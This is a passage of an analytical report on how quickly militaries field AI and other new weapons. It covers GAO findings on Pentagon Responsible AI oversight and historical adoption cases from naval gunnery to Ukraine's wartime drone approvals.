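GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides policy and guidance, which the services and agencies apply to their own projects. CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026.

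That month, the Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI plan were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

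The council through which the services share problems and solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, as a result, Air Force officials had trouble obtaining other organisations' practices while setting up their own oversight, and Joint Staff officials struggled to coordinate their part of the 2022 plan. The council still has no charter setting how often it must meet. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write one and address the staffing shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

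In the summer of 2025 GAO also surveyed ten services, commands and agencies about one AI project each. Seven expected to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, but the other three did not know whether anyone would. Four had not identified the project's operational risks. The Marine Corps said it had no Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force said suppliers disclosed too little about their models' data and algorithms. GAO warns that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. The uncertainty about monitoring is still a concern, because accuracy can fall after deployment without any obvious sign.

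The services, rather than these three people, do most of the work of overseeing the Pentagon's AI, so the vacancies mainly affect shared guidance and tools. They could slow projects that are waiting for advice, or let projects proceed with less scrutiny. The survey offers some support for the second possibility, since several projects in GAO's sample lacked a list of risks or a clear plan for monitoring.

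A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not assign the work to an office or direct money to it.

### Readiness scales for AI

Technology readiness levels also work poorly for AI. A model can reach level 7 and still fail when the input no longer resembles its training data. Browne and Bailey propose that officials judge AI against five further criteria.

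| Criterion | What officials would check |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the system stays within commanders' aims, orders and the law, even when testers try to provoke it |
| Justified confidence | Whether tests under varied and hostile conditions, including tests with human operators, support relying on it |
| Governance | Whether someone controls the versions, monitors performance and can shut the system down |
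| Data readiness | Whether the training and test data are accurate and varied enough for the mission |
| Human readiness | Whether operators have the training and procedures to use it without trusting it too much or too little |

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on all five. High accuracy could not make up for untrained operators, a problem that a single average score might hide.

The proposal is more useful as a checklist than as a measuring scale. Browne and Bailey set no numerical thresholds and concede that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement, so two officials could reach different verdicts from the same evidence. They also accept that extensive testing can slow deployment.

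An AI model that is ready for use can also stop being ready within months, after engineers retrain it or the enemy changes its camouflage. Unlike an ordinary readiness level, any approval would need to expire or trigger new tests when this happens.

### Whether weak testing slows adoption

The Pentagon's 2022 plan treated Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, because users who trust a system hesitate less to use it. Kane and Chaudhry argue against rushed evaluation for a similar reason. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it. A 30-day deadline could then put AI on every network without people using it in their work.

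Steckler describes a warship captain who postponed an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting between the US Navy and the Houthis in Yemen, because of uncertainty about using it in combat. This is a single case, told by a defence official. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, so better test results alone might not have changed the captain's mind.

People can also trust AI too much. Kane and Chaudhry warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's suggestions, which may be stronger when a model writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates. Where people usually defer in this way, weak testing would not slow adoption, and faulty systems would spread until someone noticed a failure they had caused.

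The more likely reaction probably depends on how easily users can see the errors. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new drone performs badly, "we simply stop using it". A drone crew often sees a miss within minutes and has lost only a cheap aircraft. An intelligence analyst who receives a list of proposed targets cannot see targets the model overlooked, and may never learn that one on the list was a mistake. Drone crews can therefore learn how far to trust their equipment by using it, but analysts need tests with known answers. Software that proposes targets may therefore need more testing than a new drone before anyone relies on it, even though it is easier to install.

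## Doctrine, organisation and training

Militaries do not always use systems that test well. Around 1900 the US Navy had strong evidence of a better way to fire guns at sea, some of it from one of its own ships, but officials in Washington rejected the method for about two years. A century later the US Army paired its attack helicopters with drones, but some squadrons left the drones behind when they deployed. In the 1950s the Army made the opposite mistake, reorganising its divisions for a nuclear battlefield before it had the equipment to fight on one.

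### Naval gunfire around 1900

A ship's gun moves as the ship rolls. Before 1898, the sailor who aimed it, called the pointer, estimated the range and turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to a fixed angle. He then waited for the roll to bring his sights onto the target. Because pressing the firing button took a moment, he had to decide to fire just before the sights reached it. Some guns had telescopic sights, but these recoiled with the barrel and could hit the pointer in the eye, so he rarely used them for firing.

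The historian Elting Morison (1950) traced a better method, continuous-aim firing, to Percy Scott, a British captain. While watching gunnery practice in rough weather aboard HMS *Scylla* in 1898, Scott noticed that one pointer was scoring better than the rest because he was unconsciously working his wheel back and forth to offset the ship's roll. Scott changed the gears so that any pointer could do this easily. He mounted the telescope on a sleeve, so that it stayed still when the barrel recoiled, and rigged a small moving target at the muzzle for daily practice. A pointer could now keep his sights on the target throughout the roll and fire whenever he was ready. Scott had invented none of the main parts. Ships had carried telescopic sights since 1892, and the guns and their elevating gear were older.

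In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and made two hits in total, both on its sails. Six years later one American gunner, using the new method at the same range, hit a target of 75 by 25 feet 15 times in one minute. The improvement was very large, though the comparison exaggerates it by setting a squadron's score against that of one man who was probably exceptional.

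The method reached the US Navy through William Sims, a junior officer who met Scott on the China Station in 1900. Sims altered the gear on his own ship with Scott's help, and within months his gun crews were achieving remarkable scores. Over two years he sent Washington 13 reports describing the results, the equipment and the training.

At first, officials filed the reports without replying. Sims then made his language deliberately shocking and sent copies to other officers, which forced an answer. The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the guns, argued that American equipment was as good as British, so any fault must lie with the crews and the officers who trained them. He added that continuous aim was impossible. In an experiment at the Washington Navy Yard, five men on the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

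But the bureau had run its experiment on land, where the men had to set a heavy gun in motion. At sea, the gun's inertia tends to keep it pointing the same way while the ship rolls beneath it, so the man aiming it has much less work to do. Scott and Sims were already using the method that the bureau called impossible. As the quarrel grew, officials accused Sims of falsifying evidence. He finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice, a post he held for six years.

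Officials resisted partly because Sims was a lieutenant 8,000 miles away, criticising equipment they had designed themselves. The Navy had also just beaten Spain with the old method, even though only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. But Morison puts more weight on a navy being a society as well as a fighting force. Its routines and ranks had grown up around its weapons, and officers sensed, correctly, that new weapons would disrupt both. Gunnery officers, whom their colleagues had not taken very seriously, soon became some of the most important people on a ship and were promoted accordingly.

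Morison concludes that a military service cannot reform itself without outside help, but this is a broad conclusion to draw from one case. The delay was also short by modern standards, since Roosevelt appointed Sims about two years after the first reports, whereas a typical major programme now takes seven to nine years. The Navy already had the guns and needed only new gears, better sights and practice, so the change was cheap and a president could end the officials' delay with one appointment.

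### New paths to senior rank

Stephen Rosen, a political scientist at Harvard, paid more attention to officers' careers. In a 1988 essay he argued that a new way of fighting often needs a new path to the senior ranks, so that officers who practise it are not stuck in a dead-end speciality. This makes change slow, because a navy promotes its admirals from within, and a lieutenant who takes up a new speciality may need more than two decades to become an admiral.

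The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) recounts Rosen's example of carrier aviation. The US Navy chose William Moffett, a battleship officer, as the first head of its Bureau of Aeronautics. Aviators objected at first, but Moffett proved good at explaining what carriers were for and at winning political fights. Rosen argued that the idea of the carrier as a mobile air base would have been futile if Moffett and his allies had not also won the struggle for power within the officer corps. The process took 24 years, from 1919, when the General Board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when the Navy published its carrier doctrine.

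In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen (1994) argued that armies and navies need not keep fighting the last war. According to one reader's summary of the book, peacetime innovation usually depends on respected senior officers who recognise that the strategic situation has changed and work out a new theory of how to win. They then turn the theory into tasks that units can practise, and create promotion paths for officers who practise them.

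According to a survey of the field in Small Wars Journal, Barry Posen, another political scientist, gives civilian leaders the main role. Sims's case fits Posen better than Rosen, since a president imposed the new gunnery and the careers of gunnery officers improved afterwards. Moffett's case fits Rosen better, but the 24 years from 1919 to 1943 included great improvements in aircraft as well as the struggle over careers. Rosen was also explaining large, rare changes, and most new equipment does not require a new kind of admiral.

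### Money and disruption

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that whether a country takes up an existing innovation depends on its adoption capacity, meaning its ability to meet the financial cost and make the organisational changes the innovation demands in recruiting, training and operations. According to a notice from FPRI, a think tank, his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* covers the all-big-gun battleship, the aircraft carrier, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing by non-state groups.

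High costs favour rich countries, while disruption favours organisations that can change their habits, rich or poor. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and new kinds of crews and officers, so few navies should manage to adopt them. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights, so the theory predicts that flexible groups will adopt it and rigid ones often will not.

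Testing this requires a measure of flexibility. For non-state groups, Horowitz used age, assuming that older organisations are more rigid. Two critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of history and security, objected that this did not fit the management research behind the theory and proposed size instead. Without a measure that is independent of the outcome, the argument becomes circular, because an analyst could call a force flexible because it adopted something and then use that flexibility to explain the adoption.

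The theory is also more useful for predicting who will adopt an innovation than how long adoption will take. Horowitz's main outcome is whether a state adopts an innovation, according to the *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies. Still, the distinction between financial cost and organisational disruption is useful for AI, because some of the cheapest systems require the most reorganisation.

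### Electricity as a precedent

Horowitz's cases are fairly specific weapons and methods, but AI has many uses. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) therefore compare it with electricity, which they treat as the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs many complementary changes.

Factory electrification shows the need for complementary changes. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the installed power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, but the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

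Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces follow a similar course. Most of the military benefit arrives late, and it comes from many separate uses and from more productive civilian factories. People at the time expected more dramatic uses of electricity, such as rays that would destroy whole armies. Even Bradley Fiske, who had put the first telescopic sight on a ship, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The dates below come from Ding and Dafoe, and the last column is calculated from them by subtraction.

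| Use of electricity | First military introduction | Widespread use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the Royal Navy | 1900 | 1914, with a patchy global network | 14 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–1918 | 1938, when Germany had fully equipped its air force | About 20 |
| Electric firing of British naval guns | Early 1870s | 1914, when half the battle fleet had centrally directed firing | About 40 |
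| Electrically powered machine guns for the US Army | 1950s | 1960s, in Vietnam | About 10 |

Some of this delay came from officers protecting their authority. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to make it a full part of operations. Captains had made their own decisions at sea, and radio let superiors on land give them orders. The Navy had accepted the new gunnery much sooner, perhaps partly because it raised the standing of some officers on board.

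A shortage of skilled people also slowed adoption. In 1890 Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians, but nobody formed one until the war with Spain in 1898. He complained that sailors who became good at electrical work left for civilian jobs. The British Army founded its corps of electrical and mechanical engineers only in 1942, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 members.

Ding and Dafoe argue that this need for skills favours countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. They compare Britain with Russia, which had few electrical engineers and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could learn its marching orders from its radio messages. Yet Russia's best submarines were as good as foreign ones, which suggests that general backwardness was not the whole problem. A submarine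 fleet needs a fairly small group of specialists, while electrification needs trained people in every branch. The comparison is suggestive but covers only two countries, and Russian submarines were also held back by their dependence on German engines.

If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its most important military effects could take until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe offer this as an initial guide. They accept that one case is limited evidence and that adoption may be getting faster.

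The date is weaker evidence about fielding delay than it seems, because it combines slow adoption with slow invention. Nobody had built a suitable electric machine gun before the 1950s, so the Army could not have adopted one earlier. A technology can also have important effects well before it has spread everywhere. Radio intelligence helped Britain defeat German submarines by 1918, but Ding and Dafoe date the end of military electrification to the Second World War.

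AI also has an advantage that electricity lacked, because much of it can run on computers and networks that forces already own. But many of these systems are in poor condition. Plummer (2025), a former Pentagon official now at an advocacy group, writes in *The Case for Caution* that most of the Pentagon's systems are obsolete or divided among the services and cannot safely host advanced models.

### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

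The US Army's attempt to team helicopters with drones began well. In Iraq in 2006, the 25th Combat Aviation Brigade combined Apache attack helicopters with drones from a task force called ODIN to find roadside bombs and important enemy figures. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, told Steckler that success rates rose from 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone to as much as 95 percent when they worked together. Success meant killing the enemy without American casualties. Ball was describing his own unit, and the missions may have differed in other ways.

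Task Force ODIN had armed and unarmed drones, and its soldiers kept modifying them. Where ground towers could not relay radio signals, for example, they quickly fitted drones to do it. Jamie LaValley, an Apache officer who was there, thought he was seeing the future of warfare. He later commanded one of the squadrons that tried to repeat ODIN's success, and felt the Army had gone backwards.

*Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026) is an insider's account of that attempt. From 2014 the Army put Apaches and Shadow drones in the same squadrons. It was retiring its Kiowa scout helicopters and wanted the Shadow to fill the gap temporarily. The Shadow was familiar, available and cheaper than the armed Gray Eagle drone, and its maker had designed it for Apache pilots to take control of.

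In practice the two aircraft did not suit each other. Apache crews could launch almost immediately, but the Shadow took a long time to get airborne, needed a solid runway and could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely. The squadrons trained to move undetected, but the Shadow sounded like a lawnmower. Its link to the Apache cockpit worked poorly, partly because of badly placed antennas, and the pilots were too busy to keep troubleshooting it.

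The crews were also badly matched. Officers led the helicopter platoons, and warrant officers, who are technical specialists, flew with them. The drone operators were enlisted soldiers with less training, lower pay and menial chores. Their platoon leaders did not need to have operated a drone. The Army trained the two groups in different states. It also investigated the crash of a Shadow drone almost as thoroughly as the crash of a crewed helicopter. These investigations discouraged anyone from pushing the drone to its limits to learn what it could do.

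Some squadrons left their Shadow drones behind when they deployed to the Middle East. One company commander explained that better surveillance aircraft were available there. But the Army rewarded units that persisted with them and reported success. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly because its Apache and Shadow crews were the first to qualify together at the highest level of aerial gunnery. The crews qualified in a training environment arranged around the drone's limits.

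In 2024 the Army announced that it would stop pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but months later it was still publishing papers that praised the pairing. By that December, Apache pilots from Fort Carson were trying out Gray Eagle drones in war games, according to AviationPros' *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones to Fill Void* (2024). The Shadow effort formally ended in 2025, after the Army had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

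Steckler mainly blames a culture that treated drones as accessories for helicopter pilots. His evidence also supports a simpler explanation, that the Shadow was the wrong drone to pair with helicopters. Infantry brigades had valued it for surveillance, but training could not have made it quieter or better in high wind. The squadrons that left it behind were probably right. Culture better explains why the Army chose the Shadow for this role and kept trying for ten years. The Army had copied the pairing from Iraq without the armed drones or the freedom to modify equipment, and these may have produced much of the success there.

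A warship captain put off an AI update in 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis. Steckler, who heard the story from a Navy officer in October 2025, believes the cause was missing doctrine and training. His account does not identify the ship or explain what the software did, so it is unclear whether the captain missed a useful tool or avoided a faulty one. Either way, a crew defending itself against missiles has little chance to learn new software. If Steckler is right about the cause, the Navy would have to let crews practise with such systems before they sail.

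### The Pentomic Army

A force can also change its doctrine too early. *The Pentomic Era* (Bacevich, 1986) describes how the US Army of the 1950s redesigned its divisions for nuclear war. Its leaders expected a nuclear strike to destroy any large concentration of troops, so they wanted units big enough to fight alone but small enough that a division could survive losing one to a single bomb.

The US Army divided each of its new "pentomic" divisions into five "battle groups". Each battle group had five companies, and each company had five platoons, hence the "pent" in the name. The 101st Airborne Division converted first, in autumn 1956. The new airborne division had 11,486 soldiers, down from just over 17,000. It gave up tanks, armoured carriers and its heavier guns so that aircraft could carry the whole division.

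The Army planned to blast a gap in the enemy's line with nuclear weapons and send troops through it in columns. In 1955 an armoured force in Nevada waited about two miles from a 30-kiloton explosion, set off towards its objective eight minutes after the blast, and passed within 900 metres of ground zero. The exercise showed that crews in armoured vehicles could survive and move after a nuclear explosion, but it could not test whether the plan would work against an enemy that had also survived or had its own nuclear weapons.

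The equipment did not keep up with the doctrine. In fiscal 1957 more than 43 percent of the Army's research and development money went to missiles and nuclear weapons, and only 4.5 percent to new vehicles. The armoured carriers that infantry would need on a nuclear battlefield were not fully in service by the end of the decade. Davy Crockett, a small nuclear rocket for battalions, did not arrive until 1961.

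The Kennedy administration wanted an army that could also fight without nuclear weapons, and the Army soon gave up the pentomic design. *The Pentomic Transition* notes that the Army had never used the design in combat. Plummer argues that the battle groups were too small to sustain a long fight and that the experiment left the Army less ready for real missions. He also cites Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan in the early 2000s for automated and unmanned formations. The Army spent tens of billions of dollars on the plan, then cancelled it after the technology failed to mature.

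Plummer concludes that the Pentagon should not reorganise around AI until operators trust it and know it well. Nuclear weapons are an imperfect comparison because they did work. The trouble was that political leaders were unwilling to use them on the battlefield and that the Army lacked the equipment to exploit them. His warning is still reasonable for AI that fails in unfamiliar conditions. But it takes years to develop doctrine and senior officers, and if the Navy had waited for mature aircraft before starting, carriers would have arrived even later. The Navy could start early because it kept its battleships while it learned. The Army converted its fighting divisions, so a mistake affected the forces it would have sent to war. Plummer's proposal that operators try out AI in field experiments is closer to the Navy's approach.

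### Which uses of AI fit existing routines

An officer who already reads intelligence reports can have AI summarise them without changing the unit or who makes decisions. Plummer lists intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration as uses that make sense now. Steckler likewise expects software that supports decisions to spread more easily than autonomous drones. In his view, drones that accompany crewed fighters mostly extend what air forces already do, while masses of small drones require new tactics, training and supply. The table is based on these judgements and on Horowitz's distinction between cost and disruption.

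| Use of AI | Cost of each system | What the force has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, supply forecasts, paperwork | Low | How staff check the output |
| Software that proposes targets | Low to moderate | Analysts' training, and how commanders review more proposals |
| Drones that accompany crewed fighters | High | Tactics, and how pilots share control |
| Large numbers of small drones | Low | Operators, repair, supply, and control of airspace and radio frequencies |
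| Ships without crews | High | Maintenance at sea, tactics and command |

Software that fits an existing routine may also deliver less than it could, like the single electric motor in an old factory. Suppose analysts need 60 minutes to find and confirm a target, and AI cuts this to 6. Pilots told Steckler that permission to strike took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. AI would cut the total time from 65 minutes to 11 with a five-minute wait, but only from 120 minutes to 66 with an hour's wait. A force could shorten the wait by changing its rules, but part of that time is spent judging whether civilians might die. This limit also applies to the US military's Maven targeting software.

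Small drones are cheap to buy, but bringing them into service takes a lot of work. Somebody has to keep them clear of helicopters and artillery shells, and stop friendly jammers from cutting their radio links. Units also need batteries, spare parts and people who can update the software. The drones that Replicator delivered came with no new doctrine or organisation to help units use them. Crewless ships have nobody aboard to deal with small problems. Austin Gray, an executive at a company that builds them, asks what happens when a seagull flies into the air intake, which the crew would clean out on an ordinary ship.

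Training also limits how quickly militaries can field drones. The Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and one class in August 2025 had 28 soldiers. With classes that size, it would train about 170 people a year, although the Army has other courses and could expand this one. Ukrainian soldiers told reporters that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Drones with more autonomy may need less piloting, but units would still need mechanics, mission planners and commanders who understand them.

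The Army has created careers in AI and robotics, but Steckler expects them to produce too few people. The AI officers need graduate education, and the robotics technicians will serve only in brigades and higher headquarters, not in the smaller units that do most of the fighting. He suggests recruiting from the helicopter crews whose jobs are disappearing. The Army is cutting 6,500 aviation positions over two years and halving the Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade, a change described in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack*.

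Rosen's theory suggests that those aviators will probably want to know whether they can build a career in drone units. Steckler proposes giving the units experienced officers, better pay and a proper career path. Graduates of the Army's AI scholar programme have so far done worse in promotions than the Army as a whole, which gives an ambitious captain a good reason to stay in a traditional speciality.

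## What war and rivalry speed up, and what they do not

Many people expect competition to remove delays like these. The US Navy could reject a better way of aiming its guns for two years, and the US Army could spend ten years on the wrong drone, because neither was about to lose a war over it. On this view, both would have changed quickly if an enemy had been using the better method against them. By the same reasoning, rivalry between the United States and China should bring AI into both countries' forces sooner than the history of peacetime purchases suggests.

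### Why a threat should shorten the delay

A threat makes waiting riskier. In peacetime, an official who approves a faulty weapon may get the blame for it, while one who asks for another year of tests risks little. In a war, soldiers may die for lack of the weapon, so the official who delayed it may also get the blame.

A threat can also make civilian leaders overrule the armed services. Barry Posen studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He argued that services left to themselves tend to stick to what they know, and that politicians who fear defeat intervene, often with help from dissenting officers who understand the technical details. In the late 1930s, the British government made the Royal Air Force spend more on fighters to defend the country, although the air force's leaders preferred bombers.

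Losers can also copy winners. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that states imitate the military methods of the most successful powers because failing to do so puts them at risk. Copying should save time, since a weapon that has worked in someone else's war needs less proof. But it requires a war to learn from. The US Army had no such war when it designed its pentomic divisions to fight the Soviet Union, and it rushed into a mistake because of the rivalry.

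These effects should be strongest in an active war, when every week brings evidence about which weapons work. In a peacetime arms race, officials can see some of the rival's weapons but have to guess how a battle would go. If they only fear that a rival will take the lead in future, they have to guess about the weapons too, and sceptics can reasonably ask for more time.

### Rivalry in peacetime

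In *Assessment of Accelerated Acquisition of Defense Programs* (2016), Van Atta, Kneece and Lippitz reviewed about 330 American weapons purchases since 1975 and found only 18 that the Pentagon had deliberately accelerated, mostly in wartime. None dated from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, a period they associate with the large build-up against the Soviet Union. The count is rough, because they relied on their own judgement and secret programmes may be missing. Still, it suggests that an arms race can greatly increase spending without making individual programmes faster.

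The F-117, an attack aircraft designed to be almost invisible to radar, was an exception. In the mid-1970s, civilian officials wanted an aircraft that could get through Soviet-built air defences. The Air Force saw limited value in it and had other priorities, including the fighter that became the F-16. The officials won its support by agreeing not to take the money from existing Air Force programmes. A prototype called Have Blue flew in 1977. The next year the Air Force began a secret programme to build an operational aircraft, aiming to reach initial operational capability in four years.

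William Perry, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, chaired a review every two months and made the decisions himself. When the programme manager reported a bureaucratic delay, Perry dealt with it personally. The engineers used new technology mostly where stealth required it and existing components elsewhere. Operational testing exposed problems, but the managers had accepted that risk and kept going.

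Lockheed delivered the first F-117 in 1981, and the first group entered service in 1983, five years after the programme began and six after the Have Blue demonstration. Van Atta and colleagues credit the programme with fielding an aircraft in four years, but their own dates show that this was only the target. The F-117 was still fast for a new combat aircraft; the B-2 stealth bomber took 16 years.

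The case fits Posen's theory well, since civilians imposed the aircraft on a service that doubted it. But a senior official can chair a review every two months for only a few programmes. Perry's method also depended on a modest design. From the mid-1990s the Pentagon set short deadlines for the Littoral Combat Ship, the JASSM cruise missile and the Army's Future Combat Systems, mainly because of acquisition reforms rather than an immediate threat. All three ran into serious trouble. According to Van Atta and colleagues, fast programmes succeed when managers adapt the requirements to technology already within reach.

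The Pentagon also moved quickly in the 1990s by letting commanders try out the Predator and Global Hawk surveillance drones before any service had a formal requirement for them. Dozens of these drones flew on real operations before either became a regular programme. After Global Hawk entered the ordinary acquisition system, its requirements and costs grew and its schedule slipped. The MQ-8C Fire Scout later slowed in much the same way after leaving its rapid acquisition track.

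There is less evidence that fear of a rival's future lead speeds up fielding. The Replicator program was aimed at China, and it apparently fell far short of its target by the deadline.

### Limited war and the MRAP

A state can lose a limited war without risking its own survival, as the United States could in Iraq and Afghanistan. In those wars, a service could resist fielding heavily armoured MRAP vehicles for a long time, even while its troops were dying.

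Commanders in Iraq began asking for better protection against roadside bombs in June 2003. The Marine Corps did not act on a formal urgent request in February 2005 for mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs). In March 2007, the Marine Corps and the Army still told Congress that the vehicles were an "unfunded requirement". Two months later, Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, made them the Pentagon's highest-priority purchase. Congress then created a special fund that the Pentagon could use flexibly. The MRAP reached initial operational capability in October 2007, and manufacturers had built 6,935 vehicles by March 2008.

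Nearly four years passed between the first requests and Gates's order, but only five months between the order and initial operational capability. Gates deserves only part of the credit for those five months, because the Marine Corps had placed its first orders in November 2006. The vehicles were also easy to build quickly, since South Africa, Israel and Britain had used similar ones since the 1970s and American truck makers could produce them.

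The main obstacle was getting officials to agree that the troops needed the vehicles. Van Atta and colleagues think a likely reason for the delay is that officials expected the war in Iraq to end soon. The people who approved requirements also didn't feel the threat every day, as soldiers on patrol did. The Army and Marine Corps were slow to change how they fought, too. According to Steckler, they took several years to start serious work on new doctrine for fighting insurgents.

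Fielding the vehicles this quickly was expensive. By the end of 2010 the Pentagon had funded about 26,500 of them at a cost of $40.9 billion, and at least 13,000 later became surplus. Van Atta and colleagues believe the vehicles prevented many casualties, although estimates of how many differ widely.

### The LUCAS drone

The LUCAS attack drone went from a first production contract to combat in less than a year. SpektreWorks publicly debuted it at the Pentagon on 16 July 2025 and won a $30 million contract that summer. By early December, four months after Hegseth ordered faster fielding of cheap drones, the military had a squadron of them in the Middle East, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). American forces first used LUCAS in combat in the opening strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, about seven and a half months after its debut,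 according to DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’*.

*LUCAS*, an article in a newsletter on defence acquisition, presents this as proof that rapid buying can produce a weapon fit for combat. But it also says that SpektreWorks was already making a target drone with the same airframe, which American air defence crews used for practice against Iran's Shahed. Much of the development therefore took place before the seven and a half months began.

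The United States was not yet at war with Iran when it bought and deployed LUCAS. Emulation explains the speed better than active war does. Russia had already shown in Ukraine what large numbers of Shaheds could do, so the Pentagon did not have to guess whether such a weapon would be useful.

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the LUCAS drones were "in the dozens" and not in full-rate production. He said they worked very well but would not discuss what they had hit (DefenseScoop, *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut*). A plan for mass production followed about two weeks after the combat debut, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

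The military has taken longer to integrate the drones than to field them. In October, the Army was still working out how its own units would use them (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*). The Pentagon plans to set up a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to Seapower Magazine.

### Total war and the B-29

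In a total war, a state fights for its survival with most of its resources. The United States came close to this in the Second World War. Within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it created the War Production Board, with broad powers to redirect industry.

The B-29 bomber was one of the most advanced aircraft of its time, yet it first flew in September 1942 and began combat missions in June 1944. War can therefore speed up complex weapons as well as simple ones. But the Army Air Forces rushed the B-29 into production before testing was complete, and Steckler notes that they lost more of the bombers to engine problems than to enemy fire. As with the M16 in Vietnam, fuller testing might have revealed defects that troops instead discovered in combat.

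An early start also helped get the B-29 into service quickly. The United States had about two years to prepare while other countries fought, and designers were working on the bomber well before Pearl Harbor. A country that enters a war without that time to prepare cannot count on fielding a weapon as quickly.

### Ukraine's approvals

Ukraine is the best modern test, because it has fought both kinds of war against the same enemy. From 2014 to early 2022 it fought a limited war in the eastern Donbas region. The fighting led to some small private drone makers but left the slow, Soviet-style purchasing system largely intact. Between 2014 and 2020 the armed forces received only 13 percent of the new or upgraded equipment they had asked for. About a fifth of the research projects under way in 2020 had run for 20 years or more and produced little. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition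 System Around Commercial Technology* gives these figures and blames corruption as well as bureaucracy.

The system changed only after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The two-week figure below comes from Steckler and the rest from CSIS.

| Stage in Ukraine | Before 2022 | Since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
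| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | As little as 2 weeks for unmanned systems |

Before 2022, contracting took another six months to a year, and manufacture and delivery took two to five years. Together, the five stages took roughly 7 to 28 years.

Ukraine shortened approval by dropping most of the required steps. A new system normally had to pass factory tests and state trials, receive a catalogue number and then get permission for use. Since the invasion, a new or experimental system has needed only that permission, which allows limited use in battle. Private companies now do most of the development, and engineers talk directly with soldiers, sometimes near the front. Units can also buy some equipment themselves.

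Ukraine removed more steps in March 2026. Manufacturers can now register a product without waiting for officials to confirm an urgent need. They can also sell tactical drones and jamming equipment without the standard state quality checks if they certify the product themselves and take responsibility for it, as a law firm explains in *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*.

Ukraine's approvals of new drone models have risen steeply. It approved more than 250 unmanned aerial systems in 2024, 3.5 times the total for 2022 and 2023 combined (Ukrinform, *Over 240 Ukrainian-made drone systems approved for Armed Forces in 2024*, 2025), and over 550 in 2025 (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *In 2025 Ministry of Defence authorized over 1,300 new weapons*). In the first eight months of 2026, it approved 565 Ukrainian-made systems alone (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Deep strike,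 middle strike, electronic warfare*, 2026). These totals count models and don't show how many worked well. Each additional model also gives units more parts and software to maintain.

The comparison with the years before 2022 exaggerates the effect of war, because the products changed too. The old figures cover Ukraine's weapons in general, including complicated ones, while many of the new products are cheap drones built from commercial parts. The Palyanitsa cruise missile is a fairer comparison. It went from concept to prototype in a year and a half, probably helped by existing expertise in engines and rockets. That is half the minimum time under the old system, but far longer than the few weeks a simple drone may need.

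Someone still has to do some of the skipped work. The wartime approvals expire when the war ends, and officials expect every system to go through the full process then. Meanwhile, soldiers and engineers find many of the faults at the front. Making new AI software run on a mixture of handmade and factory-built drones takes hours of engineering. An American company told Steckler that the catapults for larger drones reliably break after about 20 launches. The 20-year research projects were mostly waste, but one would expect problems like these if part of the peacetime delay had been spent on necessary work.

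### What Ukraine's drones can do alone

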